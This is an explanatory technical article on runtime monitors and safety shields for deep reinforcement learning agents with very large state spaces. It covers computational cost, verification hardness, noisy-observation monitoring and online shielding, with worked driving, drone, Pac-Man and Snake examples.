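# Runtime monitoring of deep reinforcement learning agents with very large state spaces

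## What a runtime monitor does and what it must scale with

A runtime monitor is a program that observes a running system and estimates whether a safety violation is coming. Engineers have long used runtime monitors on conventional software and machinery, but monitoring a deep reinforcement learning agent is harder. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts learns to choose actions that bring more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network stores what the agent has learned, which lets the agent work directly from camera images or long lists of sensor readings. Such agents have beaten professional Go players, steered high-altitude balloons and controlled robot hands.

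An agent trained to maximize reward can learn unsafe behavior. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to speed because it is rewarded for arriving early. Testing before deployment finds some of these faults but cannot cover every traffic situation. A runtime monitor has to assess only the agent's current situation, and if it gives a warning early enough, a human driver or an emergency brake can take over.

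### A driving agent

The running example here is a simulated car, one of the systems on which Zolfagharian and colleagues tested their monitor. The car drives on a three-lane road among other vehicles. At each time step, the agent receives its state, a full description of its situation, as 15 numbers for the motion of its own car and of the vehicles within range. It then takes one of five actions: move left, move right, accelerate, brake, or carry on as before. An episode, one run from a starting state to an end state, lasts at most 30 steps and stops early if the car commits a safety violation by hitting another vehicle.

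The task closely resembles one in highway-env, an open-source driving simulator with the same five actions. Highway-env runs at one decision per second by default, so 30 steps would be half a minute of driving. EnvPool, a library that offers the same task, describes each vehicle by five numbers (whether it is present, two coordinates and two velocities), so three vehicles would take 15 numbers.

The usual mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has five parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there. The agent's policy is the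 rule it uses to choose an action in each state.

Many agents, the driving agent among them, choose by way of Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the agent's estimate of the total future reward from taking that action now:

Q(s, a) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at this step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The driving agent's network produces five Q-values at every step, and the policy takes the action with the largest. Suppose a slow lorry is ahead and the left lane is free. "Move left" might then score 8.1, "brake" 7.4 and "accelerate" 3.0, and the car changes lane.

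Q-values measure reward, so they reflect danger only through its effect on reward. Before rescaling, the driving agent earns 0.4 points per step for driving fast and 0.1 for keeping to the rightmost lane, and loses 10 for a collision. Five low Q-values may mean that a crash is close or that the car is stuck in slow traffic, where it can earn little reward. A monitor that uses Q-values has to learn to distinguish these cases.

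### From observation to alarm

At every time step, a monitor observes the agent, estimates the risk, and responds if the estimate exceeds a threshold. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the probability that the system breaks a safety rule within the next h steps (h is the horizon), given everything that has happened so far.

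The simplest driving monitor computes the time to collision, the time until impact if the car keeps its present velocity. A gap of 30 metres that closes at 6 metres per second gives five seconds. Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues (2024) found in *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems* that this straight-line assumption predicts badly on turns, and fitted a curve through the last few observed states instead. Their error bound grows the further ahead they predict, so a longer horizon gives earlier warning but worse predictions.

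Neither method deals with chance or with poor sensors. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (van der Maas and Junges, 2025) works through a small example with both. A car drives on a road with icy patches, and its sensor cannot distinguish an icy road from having slid off the road. If the readings are dry, icy, icy, three sequences of states fit them, with a total probability of 22/40. The one in which the car is still on the ice accounts for 9/40, and the two in which it has left the road account for 13/40. The risk is therefore 13/22, or about 0.59, up from 0.1 after the first icy reading. A monitor with a threshold of 0.25 raises the alarm only after the second icy reading. This risk concerns where the car is now; a predictive monitor extends the same calculation to the states that the car could reach within the horizon.

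### Warning and blocking

Some monitors only warn, but a shield is a monitor that also blocks or replaces actions it classifies as unsafe. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to install one. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, which would omit "accelerate" when the driving agent is behind a slow lorry. A post-shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe, for example changing "accelerate" to "brake".

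A warning leaves the response to whoever receives it. *SafetyDrift* (2026), which describes a monitor for AI agents that act through software, lists the options after an alarm: block the action, warn the agent, pause for human approval, or suggest a safer alternative. Zolfagharian and colleagues chose to issue warnings so that engineers can attach whatever safety mechanism suits the application.

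The two designs also calculate different things. A shield has to evaluate actions that the agent has not taken. In the probabilistic shields that Könighofer and colleagues describe, an action counts as safe if the probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps afterwards stays at or below a set limit, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. Calculating this probability requires a model of the environment, and the guarantee holds only as far as the model is right. A warning monitor such as the one in *SMARLA* estimates how likely a violation is if the agent keeps following its own policy, so the two results can differ greatly. If the car could still brake in time, a shield may classify a fast approach as safe, while a monitor trained on this agent's habit of braking late would raise the alarm.

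### Missed violations, false alarms and lead time

A missed violation is an unsafe episode in which the monitor raised no alarm before the violation. The false alarm rate is the share of safe episodes in which the monitor raised an alarm. Lead time is the number of steps between an alarm and the violation it predicts.

A hypothetical example shows the trade-off among missed collisions, false alarms and lead time. Suppose the driving agent completes 1,000 episodes, of which 60 end in a collision and 940 do not. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor catches 45 collisions, misses 15 and raises a false alarm in 19 safe episodes, a rate of 2%. Its average lead time is four steps. If the threshold is lowered to 0.25, every earlier alarm still occurs, at least as early as before. The monitor now misses only 6 collisions and the average lead time rises to seven steps, but there are 94 false alarms,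 a rate of 10%. Because safe episodes are so much more common than collisions, 94 of the 148 alarms are now false. A driver who gets nearly two false alarms for every true one may well start ignoring them. When Zolfagharian and colleagues varied their own threshold between 25% and 75%, the errors shifted in the same directions.

A monitor gives a verdict at every step, so even a low false-alarm rate per step can produce a high rate per episode. If each verdict in a safe episode had an independent 1% chance of being a false alarm, about 26% of safe 30-step episodes would contain at least one.

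Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) monitor robot arms in *Progress Probes P²*. To balance false alarms against late detection, they have the designer minimise the false alarm rate plus λ times the average time to detection, where λ expresses how much an early alarm is worth. The average covers only the failures that the monitor caught, so a monitor that catches a few obvious failures early and misses the rest would score well. Lead-time figures therefore mean little without the number of missed failures.

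### What a monitor may see

Some monitors use only the agent's inputs and outputs. Henzinger and colleagues' monitor uses even less. It receives only the observed states, with no information about the controller. Such monitors work with any agent, including one whose maker keeps the network secret, but they have to infer what the agent will do from its observed behavior.

Other monitors read the Q-values. For the driving agent, this adds five numbers per step, which show how the agent ranks "brake" against "accelerate" before the car moves. Zolfagharian and colleagues call this black-box monitoring because it needs neither the network's weights nor its training data. That is a loose use of the term, since the monitor still needs access to Q-values. Many agents have a policy network that outputs an action but no Q-values, and an outside supplier may not expose Q-values even when the agent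 computes them.

The third kind of monitor reads the network's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way from input to action. Bhardwaj and colleagues did this with a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They fitted a linear function to activations from successful runs only, used it to estimate how much of the task remained, and raised an alarm when the robot fell too far behind the usual schedule. Reading activations adds little computation, since the policy has already produced them. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' tests, three other monitors of this kind took 0.12 to 0.18 milliseconds per verdict, compared with 0.25 to 7.3 milliseconds for two that analysed the camera images afresh. However, such a monitor has to be refitted for each new network.

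### Five costs of scale

The state space is the set of all possible states. For the driving agent, rounding each of the 15 numbers to one of ten values still leaves 10¹⁵ states. Könighofer and colleagues say the best shielding methods can handle billions of states, which is several orders of magnitude fewer, and a car with a camera has a far larger state space than the driving agent. People call a monitoring method "scalable" when it can handle state spaces this large, but the word covers five separate requirements, and a method can lower one by raising another.

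The first is computation before deployment. The standard calculation for a shield takes time proportional to the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon. For 10¹⁵ states, five actions and 30 steps, this is 1.5 × 10¹⁷ updates, or nearly five years at a billion per second. The calculation takes this long mainly because of the number of states, which grows tenfold with every number added to the state description. Some exact monitoring problems are also provably hard for more fundamental reasons.

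The second constraint is memory. A table with one byte for each of those states would take up a petabyte (a thousand terabytes), more than any car carries. Van der Maas and Junges list limited memory among the basic constraints on a monitor, so they build monitors as small automata that do no probability calculations while the car is moving.

Third, the monitor must reach each verdict in the time between two decisions. One second is ample for the driving agent, but robots allow less. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, warns that monitors built on large language or vision models may be too slow for fast control. Published timings may not be directly comparable. *ReAP* (2026), which tests failure monitors for robots, lists times from about 10 to 776 milliseconds, compared with 67 milliseconds for the robot's policy. It lists one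 monitor, SAFE-MLP, at 67 milliseconds too, but Bhardwaj and colleagues measured the same monitor at 0.12 milliseconds. The longer time probably includes running the policy.

Fourth, a monitor that learns from examples needs examples of violations, and a good agent produces few. Zolfagharian and colleagues ran the driving agent for 4,000 episodes to collect 222 unsafe ones. An agent that crashed once in a thousand episodes would have needed about 222,000 episodes to produce as many.

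The last of the five is the accuracy lost by saving on the other four. Skurka and colleagues measure this loss against an ideal monitor, which makes the best possible risk estimate from what it can observe. Even the ideal monitor errs, because its observations are incomplete. A practical monitor errs more when its designers treat many states as one, leave out variables or train on too few episodes.

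The same study compared four monitors and shows how much the resources they need can differ. The benchmark has 2,161 states, and in it one robot tracks another and the risk is a collision.

| Monitor | Time to build | Time per verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Markov model with fixed probabilities | 9 seconds | 1.8 milliseconds |
| Markov model with a range for each probability | 110 seconds | 20 milliseconds |
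| Regression on recorded data | 10 seconds | 0.003 milliseconds |
| Neural network with a statistical correction | 345 seconds | 1.6 milliseconds |

Regression was more than 6,000 times faster than the slowest monitor, but it tracked the ideal monitor poorly across the benchmarks. The slowest monitor, which assumes the worst within each range of probabilities, was the most dependable because it rarely underestimated the risk. On a smaller version of the task, the model with fixed probabilities underestimated the risk in almost half of the test cases. But on the largest benchmark, which had 21,520 states and observation sequences about ten times as long, the slowest monitor's experiment had not finished after 12 hours.

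Continued learning means changes to the agent's policy after engineers have built or calibrated its monitor. It is a source of error separate from the five costs, because even a monitor with unlimited computing power that predicted the old policy perfectly could be wrong about the new one.

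## Proofs that exact monitoring becomes too costly

An exact monitor gives the true risk in every state the agent could meet, to the extent that its model of the world is right. The most direct way to build one is to calculate every risk in advance and store the results in a table. If k variables describe a state and each takes one of b values, there are bᵏ states. The driving agent has 15 variables with ten values each, which gives 10¹⁵ states. At one byte per state, the table would fill one petabyte. A shield needs a separate entry for each of the five actions in every state, so its table would fill five petabytes.

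Small changes to the description make the table far larger. Rounding each number to one of 20 values instead of ten multiplies the table's size by 2¹⁵, or about 33,000. Adding one more vehicle, described by five numbers with ten values each, multiplies it by 100,000. An agent that works from a single 84-by-84-pixel greyscale image with 256 brightness levels has 256⁷⁰⁵⁶ possible inputs, a number with almost 17,000 digits.

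### Why the raw count overstates the difficulty

Most of these states never occur. Two cars cannot occupy the same piece of road, and nearly all possible images are random noise. Many of the remaining states differ only in ways that don't affect safety.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) measured how much the state space shrinks when a designer leaves out details that don't affect safety. They built a shield for the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player eats dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. Each dot is either present or eaten, so it doubles the number of states. Dots affect the score but not whether a ghost catches the player. Leaving them out reduced one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹².

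That was still too many to handle at once, so the researchers looked only ten steps ahead. They calculated the risk for one position at a time, using only the states the game could reach within those steps. They also treated each ghost separately and ignored ghosts too far away to matter. Each calculation then covered about a million states. The largest maze, with four ghosts, took 269,426 calculations and about five and a half hours on one processor core.

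These simplifications made the shield less effective where the game was hardest. In a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. With three ghosts in a larger maze, the share rose only from 1% to 7%. In the largest maze, the agent won no games with or without the shield, although its average score improved. Jansen and colleagues attribute this to the ten-step horizon, which is too short for the shield to stop the ghosts from encircling the player. Treating the ghosts separately can also hide danger. If two ghosts approach from opposite ends of a corridor, the player can escape either one by running towards the other, so each separate calculation gives a low risk even though capture is certain.

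When Könighofer and colleagues judged in 2025 that the best shielding methods can handle billions of states, they cited a later version of the Pac-Man study as evidence. That figure therefore applies to a game that researchers could divide into small parts and whose rules they fully knew. A designer might shrink the driving agent's 10¹⁵ states in a similar way, perhaps by keeping only the distances between cars and dropping their absolute positions. Doing the same for a camera image is much harder, because no single pixel is safe to ignore.

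### Computing the dangerous states backwards

The calculation behind a shield starts from the violations and works backwards. Könighofer and colleagues explain it with a delivery drone that flies among buildings in a southwesterly wind. A small version of their example has a grid of 25 cells, with columns 1 to 5 and rows A to E, where row A is at the bottom. A building fills cells 5A to 5D. At each step the drone flies one cell north or east, but a gust may carry it one cell northeast instead. A drone that reaches row E, north of the building, is out of danger.

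The algorithm assumes worst-case wind. It starts with a set of dangerous states that contains only the four cells of the building. It then adds every cell from which each of the drone's actions could lead into the set, and repeats this until the set stops growing.

In the first round, the algorithm adds 4A, 4B and 4C. From 4A, for example, flying east hits the building at once, and flying north hits it if a gust comes. Cell 4D stays out of the set because flying north from there leads to 4E or 5E, both above the building. The second round adds 3A and 3B, from which a gust can carry the drone into column 4 whichever action it takes. The third round adds 2A. The algorithm stops after the fourth round, which adds nothing because flying north from 1A leads to 1B or, with a gust, to 2B, and neither is in the set. The numbers in the grid show the round in which the algorithm added each cell.

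| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **E** | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| **D** | safe | safe | safe | safe | building |
| **C** | safe | safe | safe | 1 | building |
| **B** | safe | safe | 2 | 1 | building |
| **A** | safe | 3 | 2 | 1 | building |

A shield blocks any action that could lead into a numbered cell. In 1A it blocks "east", three steps before any collision could happen. From every safe cell, at least one action keeps the drone in safe cells whatever the wind does, so the shield can prevent collisions indefinitely.

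A careful implementation examines each possible move only once, so its running time is linear in the size of the map of states and moves. That is trivial for one drone. But if a second drone shares the airspace, a state has to include both positions, and there are 25² = 625 states. With ten drones there are 25¹⁰, or about 95 trillion. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, so the running time does too.

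If the designer knows how often gusts occur, the same backward sweep can calculate probabilities. Let x_h(s) be the lowest achievable probability of a collision within h steps from state s. It equals 1 if s is a collision, and otherwise

x_h(s) = minimum over actions a of Σ T(s, a, s′) · x_{h−1}(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and x₀(s) = 0 for every state that is not a collision. Suppose a gust disturbs one move in ten. The risk within four steps is then 0.271 in 4A, 0.028 in 3A and 0.001 in 2A, where only three gusts in a row would cause a collision. A shield that tolerates a 5% risk would let the drone enter 2A and 3A, which the worst-case shield forbids. This is the calculation that would take nearly five years for the driving agent.

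### Verifying the policy network

A shield's calculation considers only what the agent could do, without its policy. Verification tools instead analyse the policy network itself, using algebra that covers whole regions of states at once. For the driving agent, a typical check would be whether "accelerate" ever has the highest Q-value when a car is less than ten metres ahead. If the tool proves that this never happens, a monitor need not watch for that error.

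Theorists have proved that questions of this form are NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast method for solving any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

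The reason is that, in the most common design, each neuron is either off or on. It adds up its weighted inputs and applies the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x), so it outputs 0 when off and passes the sum along unchanged when on. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) uses this fact to show that the problem belongs to NP. For any guess about which neurons are on, the network becomes a linear function, and linear programming, a standard method, quickly finds a suitable input or shows that there is none for that guess. But a network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns to guess from, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

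Theorists show that the problem is as hard as any in NP by translating logic puzzles into networks. For example, with 1 for true and 0 for false, the condition "a or c is true, or b is false" can be written as 1 − ReLU(b − a − c), which equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it does not. One neuron can therefore represent one condition, and a few more can force the inputs to be 0 or 1. A tool that could quickly find an input satisfying the whole network could also quickly solve any puzzle made of such conditions, which is an NP-complete problem.

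*Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) corrects flaws in the earlier proofs of this result and extends membership in NP to networks with any piecewise-linear activation function. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) proves NP-completeness for a logic that expresses questions about whether a ReLU network has an input with given properties.

*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that the problem stays NP-complete for networks only four neurons wide, if they can be deep. Its proof concerns networks that repeatedly process their own output, much as a policy acts on situations its earlier actions helped to create. Unrolling T repetitions gives one network T times as deep. If the number of repetitions has no limit, networks of this width can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can decide in every case whether they will ever reach a bad output. A monitor that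 looks a fixed number of steps ahead avoids this undecidability, but its calculation may still take exponentially long.

NP-completeness means that no known tool is fast on every network, but a tool may still be fast on most networks that engineers train. The difficulty grows with the size of the network, regardless of the number of states. To find only the agent's current action, a monitor can run the network once on the current state, which takes a fraction of a second. Verification takes a lot of computation because it covers all states in advance.

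In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compare 13 verification tools, run on rented computers of equal cost with a time limit for each problem. The winner of the main track, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems. It computes upper and lower bounds on the network's outputs and splits the problem into smaller cases where the bounds are too loose. The runner-up settled 3,108 problems, and its developers created it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

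One group of problems comes from ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its networks have 300 neurons, five inputs and five pieces of advice to choose from, so they resemble a small driving policy. When researchers first posed these problems, some took days and others never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all 186, each within two minutes. The 2³⁰⁰ patterns don't prevent a solution in practice, because the bounds rule out vast numbers of patterns at once.

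Most of the other problems are local, such as checking whether tiny changes to one picture can alter the network's answer. A group called cersyve comes closest to what an exact monitor would need. Each of its problems combines a policy, a model of the system it controls and a safety certificate, which is a function that marks states as safe. The tools have to check, for every state within given limits, that the marked states contain no violation and that the system never leaves them, just as the drone could always remain among the safe cells. Three tools settled all 12 problems, proving six certificates correct and finding errors in the other six. But the systems had only two to six state variables, while the driving agent has 15.

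In the hardest group, which consisted of image classifiers, the best tool settled 38 of 60 problems (63%). That figure exaggerates the difficulty, because the organisers chose the problems partly because the same tool had failed to solve them before. The tool had run out of time on only 5% of the 60,000 problems from which they chose. The tools can also be wrong, so a "proof" from one depends on the quality of its code. Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect or unsupported answer from the winner and 94 from the tool in fourth place.

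A correct proof about the network alone does not show that the agent is safe. For example, a policy proven never to accelerate within ten metres of another car may still crash when that car brakes hard. To rule out crashes, the tool also needs a model of the traffic and must follow the policy through many steps.

### Monitors that see only noisy observations

All these calculations assume that the monitor can observe the current state exactly. *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) studies monitors that receive only imprecise observations. In its main example, an aircraft is about to land while a maintenance vehicle may cross the runway. A sensor system on the aircraft estimates the vehicle's position, sometimes wrongly, and the monitor has to determine whether landing has become too risky.

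The example contains two kinds of uncertainty. The designer may know how often the sensor is wrong, and can describe this with probabilities. But the designer may have no figures for whether the vehicle will wait or cross, and has to allow for every possibility. Computer scientists call such open choices nondeterminism. To be on the safe side, the monitor reports the highest risk that any way of making these choices could produce:

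R(τ) = maximum over σ of Σ Pr_σ(π | τ) · r(π)

τ is the sequence of observations so far, and σ is a rule for making the unknown choices. The sum runs over every path π that the system may have taken. Pr_σ(π | τ) is the probability of that path given the observations, and r(π) is the risk in the path's final state, such as the probability of a crash within the next h steps.

The monitor can easily keep up with the observations if the model contains only one kind of uncertainty. If the model has only open choices, the monitor keeps a list of the states that fit the observations so far. After each new observation, it replaces them with the states they could lead to that also fit the new observation. The risk is then the highest risk of any state on the list. If the model has only probabilities, the monitor keeps one probability for each state and updates them all by Bayes' rule, as in the icy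 road example. In both cases, memory grows only in proportion to the number of states.

When the model contains both random and open choices, each way of making the open choices leads to a different set of probabilities. The monitor can discard any set that is a mixture of others, because a mixture is never riskier than the riskiest set in it, but it has to keep the rest. Junges and colleagues proved that the number of remaining sets can still grow exponentially with the size of the model. For every n, they constructed a model with 2n + 1 states in which 2ⁿ sets remain.

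A vehicle parked at an airport illustrates the proof. It is in one of 30 hangars, all equally likely, and the driver parked it at either the front or the back. Nobody knows how the driver chooses, and the choice may depend on the hangar. For example, the driver might park at the back in hangar 7 and at the front in all the others. The model has only 61 states (two for each hangar and one starting state), but the monitor has to keep a set of probabilities for each of the 2³⁰ possible combinations of choices, which is more than a billion.

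The monitor cannot safely save work by dropping any one of the sets, because in a slightly extended model some later sequence of observations will make it underestimate the risk. It also cannot safely round small probabilities down to zero, because there is no limit to how wrong the resulting estimate can be. In one example, a monitor that ignores a state with a probability of 1/4 treats the next observation as impossible.

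This exponential growth comes from updating probabilities step by step. Junges and colleagues found another method that takes only polynomial time. After recording a sequence of observations, the monitor unrolls the model, which means copying the states for each time step, so that "vehicle on the runway at step 4" and "vehicle on the runway at step 5" become separate states. Any path that contradicts an observation goes back to the start, so only paths that fit the whole record reach the end. From there, each path continues to "violation" with a probability equal to the risk in its last state, and otherwise to "no violation". The highest probability of reaching "violation" equals R(τ). A model checker, a program that calculates such probabilities for Markov decision processes, finds it by linear programming.

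The method is fast because a monitor has to deal only with the sequence of observations that has already occurred. Planning under partial observation has to prepare for every sequence that might occur, and Könighofer and colleagues note that this can be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves it in every case.

However, the bound is polynomial in the number of observations and the number of explicitly listed states and transitions, not in the number of variables. For the driving agent, the calculation still starts from 10¹⁵ states. Memory use also grows with every observation.

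Junges and colleagues tested both methods on eight models, using one core of a laptop. For each model they generated 50 sequences of 500 observations and abandoned a sequence if any verdict took longer than a second. The table shows how many of the 50 sequences each method completed.

| Model | States | Step-by-step tracking | Unrolling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft and ground vehicle | 20,910 | 50 | 50 |
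| Same, with a more complex sensor | 20,232 | 0 | 50 |
| Same, larger version | 41,820 | 0 | 11 |
| Robot that may run out of power | 45,073 | 50 | 50 |
| Same, with a more complex sensor | 90,145 | 50 | 46 |
| Robot avoiding another whose intention is hidden | 377,101 | 50 | 45 |
| Robot avoiding another that is often out of view | 1,001 | 25 | 50 |
| Same, larger version | 2,161 | 1 | 49 |

The number of states in a model was a poor predictor of how hard it was to track. Tracking worked on the largest model but failed on almost every sequence from one with 2,161 states. The difficulty depends mainly on how many states fit the observations and on how much the open choices change their probabilities. A robot that is out of view could be in many places, but a visible robot with an unknown intention leaves only a few possibilities. Because few states fit the observations in the largest model,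 unrolling it over 500 observations produced only about 1,700 states on average, although 500 full copies would have contained 189 million.

With an exact solver, unrolling took an average of 1.3 to 22.4 seconds per completed sequence, depending on the model, or at most about 45 milliseconds per verdict. A second solver, which computes successive approximations, was usually faster. It completed all 50 sequences for the 41,820-state model but only 35 for the 2,161-state model, because it performs poorly when the observations are very unlikely.

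None of the eight models contained a neural network. The method needs one model that combines the environment and the controller. To apply it to a deep reinforcement learning agent, someone would have to either record what the network does in every state or treat its actions as open choices. The second option keeps the model manageable, but the monitor would then raise alarms about actions the agent would never take.

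### What test runs can establish

Testing avoids the need for a model. Suppose an agent completes n independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Any failure rate above 3/n would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, so 3/n is an upper limit on the failure rate with 95% confidence. After 3,000 episodes without a collision, for example, engineers can say that the driving agent crashes in at most about one episode in 1,000.

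This formula does not depend on the number of states or on the size or complexity of the network, so it works equally well for an agent with 15 inputs and for one with a camera. But it requires that the policy stay the same and that the test traffic be like the traffic on the road.

But 3/n limits the average failure rate over all episodes, while a monitor has to estimate the risk in the agent's current situation. Suppose one traffic situation arises once in 10,000 episodes and always ends in a collision. The probability that it never comes up in 3,000 test episodes is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or 74%. If the agent has no other faults, its failure rate is one in 10,000, well within the test's limit of one in 1,000. Yet a monitor built from those episodes would probably have no example of the one situation in which it should raise the alarm.

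Engineers could divide the states into groups and check that the agent visits each group many times without a failure. To be 95% confident that the risk of failure in a single group is below one in 1,000, they need about 3,000 independent visits with no failures, so a million groups would need three billion. Being 95% confident about all the groups at once requires more visits to each, because with a million groups some will show no failures by luck. A cautious calculation sets 1,000,000 × (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05, where p is the one-in-1,000 risk and n is the number of visits per group, which gives about 16,800 visits per group. The agent will also visit some groups less often than others. For a situation that arises once in 10,000 episodes, even 3,000 visits would take about 30 million episodes of driving.

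## Monitors with guarantees that examine only part of the state space

A table of risks has an entry for every state, although an agent visits only a tiny fraction of them. Researchers have found three ways to keep a mathematical guarantee without filling in the whole table. One is to calculate risks while the agent runs, only for states it could soon reach. Another is to shrink the model by leaving out features or splitting it into parts that a computer can handle one at a time. A third is to learn a compact model from recorded runs, with a margin of error on every probability.

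### Calculating risks just before each decision

Online shielding calculates the risk of an agent's next choices in the time between its decisions. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that inspects machines in a factory, where transporters use the same narrow corridors. The robot has a real choice only where corridors meet. While it travels down one corridor, a computer can work out how risky each exit from the next junction will be.

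*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) extended the tests to deep reinforcement learning. When the agent enters a corridor, the shield builds a small MDP that starts from the current state. Until the agent reaches the junction, only the other agents make choices, so the model first branches into all the situations the agent might find on arrival. For each situation, the shield adds every state that could follow within the next h steps. For each exit a, a model checker calculates val(a), the lowest achievable probability of a violation within those steps if the agent takes that exit. This is the same minimum that the backward sweep calculates for the drone, but it covers far fewer states.

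The shield then compares the exits with each other. It allows exit a if

δ · val(a) ≤ val(a*)

where a* is the safest exit and δ is a threshold between 0 and 1 that the designer sets. With δ = 0.5, an exit may be at most twice as risky as the safest one. If three exits carry risks of 2%, 3% and 10%, the shield allows the first two and blocks the third.

This rule always leaves at least one exit open, but it can be too strict or too permissive at the extremes. If one exit has no risk, the shield blocks every exit that has any, however small. If the safest exit has a risk of 50%, a shield with δ = 0.5 allows even an exit that is certain to lead to a collision. The researchers therefore also describe a fixed limit λ on the risk itself. When no exit meets that limit, the shield allows only the safest one.

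The designer must supply the map, the safety rule and a model of every other agent, with a probability for each choice at each junction, but doesn't have to write out the full MDP. Könighofer and colleagues suggest estimating these probabilities by watching the other agents, perhaps on a smaller map first.

### Why the horizon sets the cost

The computation that online shielding needs for each verdict depends on how many different futures fit within the horizon, and no longer directly on the total number of states. If the agent and one other agent each have three exits at every junction, each round of decisions has nine possible combinations. Five rounds give 9⁵ = 59,049 branches, and ten give 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. Branches that lead to the same state merge, so the model checker handles fewer than this, but the number still grows steeply on a large map.

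Könighofer and colleagues measured the growth on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which each player steers a long snake through a maze of corridors. A player wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by making the other snake crash. The shield must keep its snake's head from hitting the other snake or its own body. The researchers timed 200 shield calculations on a laptop processor, with horizons from 10 to 29 steps.

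| Horizon | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 17 steps | under 1 second | under 1 second |
| 20 steps | under 1 second | about 3 seconds |
| Close to 30 steps | over 10 seconds | minutes |

The calculation time hardly differed between snakes of length 10 and 15, even though the number of possible game positions grows exponentially with length, because a longer body can bend in more ways. This is good evidence that the method works with a large state space as long as the horizon is short.

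The offline shield for Pac-Man took about five and a half hours to compute, with a horizon of only ten steps. The comparison with the online shield is rough because the games differ. An offline shield also has to be computed only once, while an online shield that takes one second per decision would use as much computing time after about 20,000 decisions. But with an online shield, the user doesn't have to wait hours before starting the agent or store a huge table.

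The driving agent would benefit much less, because it decides at every step and leaves the shield only one second. If each of two other cars can respond to each of the agent's five actions in three ways, each step has 45 combinations, and five steps give about 185 million branches before any branches are merged. Könighofer and colleagues say the method would probably not work at all where every state requires a decision.

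The method also sets no upper limit on the time a single calculation can take. The agent may reach the junction before the shield has finished, so online shielding suits only agents that can safely wait, such as a factory robot but not a car on a motorway. The horizon must also be long enough for the shield to detect junctions where every exit is dangerous before the agent arrives at one, so the researchers recommend making it longer than the distance between neighbouring junctions.

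Calculating on demand also helps an agent that is unsure what it sees. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) describes a shield that receives a set of states the agent might be in instead of a single state. The number of possible sets doubles with each state the perception system can report, so a complete table quickly becomes too large, but an online shield needs entries only for the sets that come up.

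### Training with a shield and playing without one

Könighofer and colleagues first trained a simple Snake agent whose only input was the distance to the next apple. With a shield that looked 15 steps ahead, the agent never lost a training game to a collision. After training, it won 96 of 100 games with the shield still on. An agent that trained and played without a shield won 54.

They then trained deep Q-learning agents, whose neural networks estimate Q-values, for 270,000 steps. An agent behind an ordinary shield never crashes, so it gets no signal that the blocked actions are dangerous. The researchers therefore added "informed" shields, which penalized the agent 100 points for every action they blocked. They used two reward schemes. One rewarded eating apples and produced a cautious snake, while the other encouraged the snake to cut off its opponent.

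Under both schemes, every shielded agent earned more reward during training than the unshielded one. But a very strict shield, with a risk limit of 1%, kept the snake away from apples whenever there was slight danger, which gave its opponent time to eat its own apples.

Every 10,000 steps, the researchers switched the shield off and let the current policy play 1,000 games. In these games, the agents trained without a shield collided less often than most of those trained with one. Penalties from a strict shield made the cautious snake considerably safer, but helped the aggressive one less. The table shows how many of 1,000 games the aggressive snake won after training.

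| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield (1% limit) |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Ordinary shield, 1% limit | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield, 1% limit | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, 50% limit | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, no snake lost through a collision, and the remaining losses came from opponents that finished their apples first. The training method made little difference with the shield on but a large difference without it, because the shielded agents had never learned to avoid the collisions that the shield prevented. The researchers suspect that the agents learned so little from the penalties because these applied to moves that could lead to a crash several steps later, rather than to the move that causes the crash. The results come from one game, but they suggest that an agent trained behind a shield should keep the shield after training.

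### A limit on each action does not limit the total

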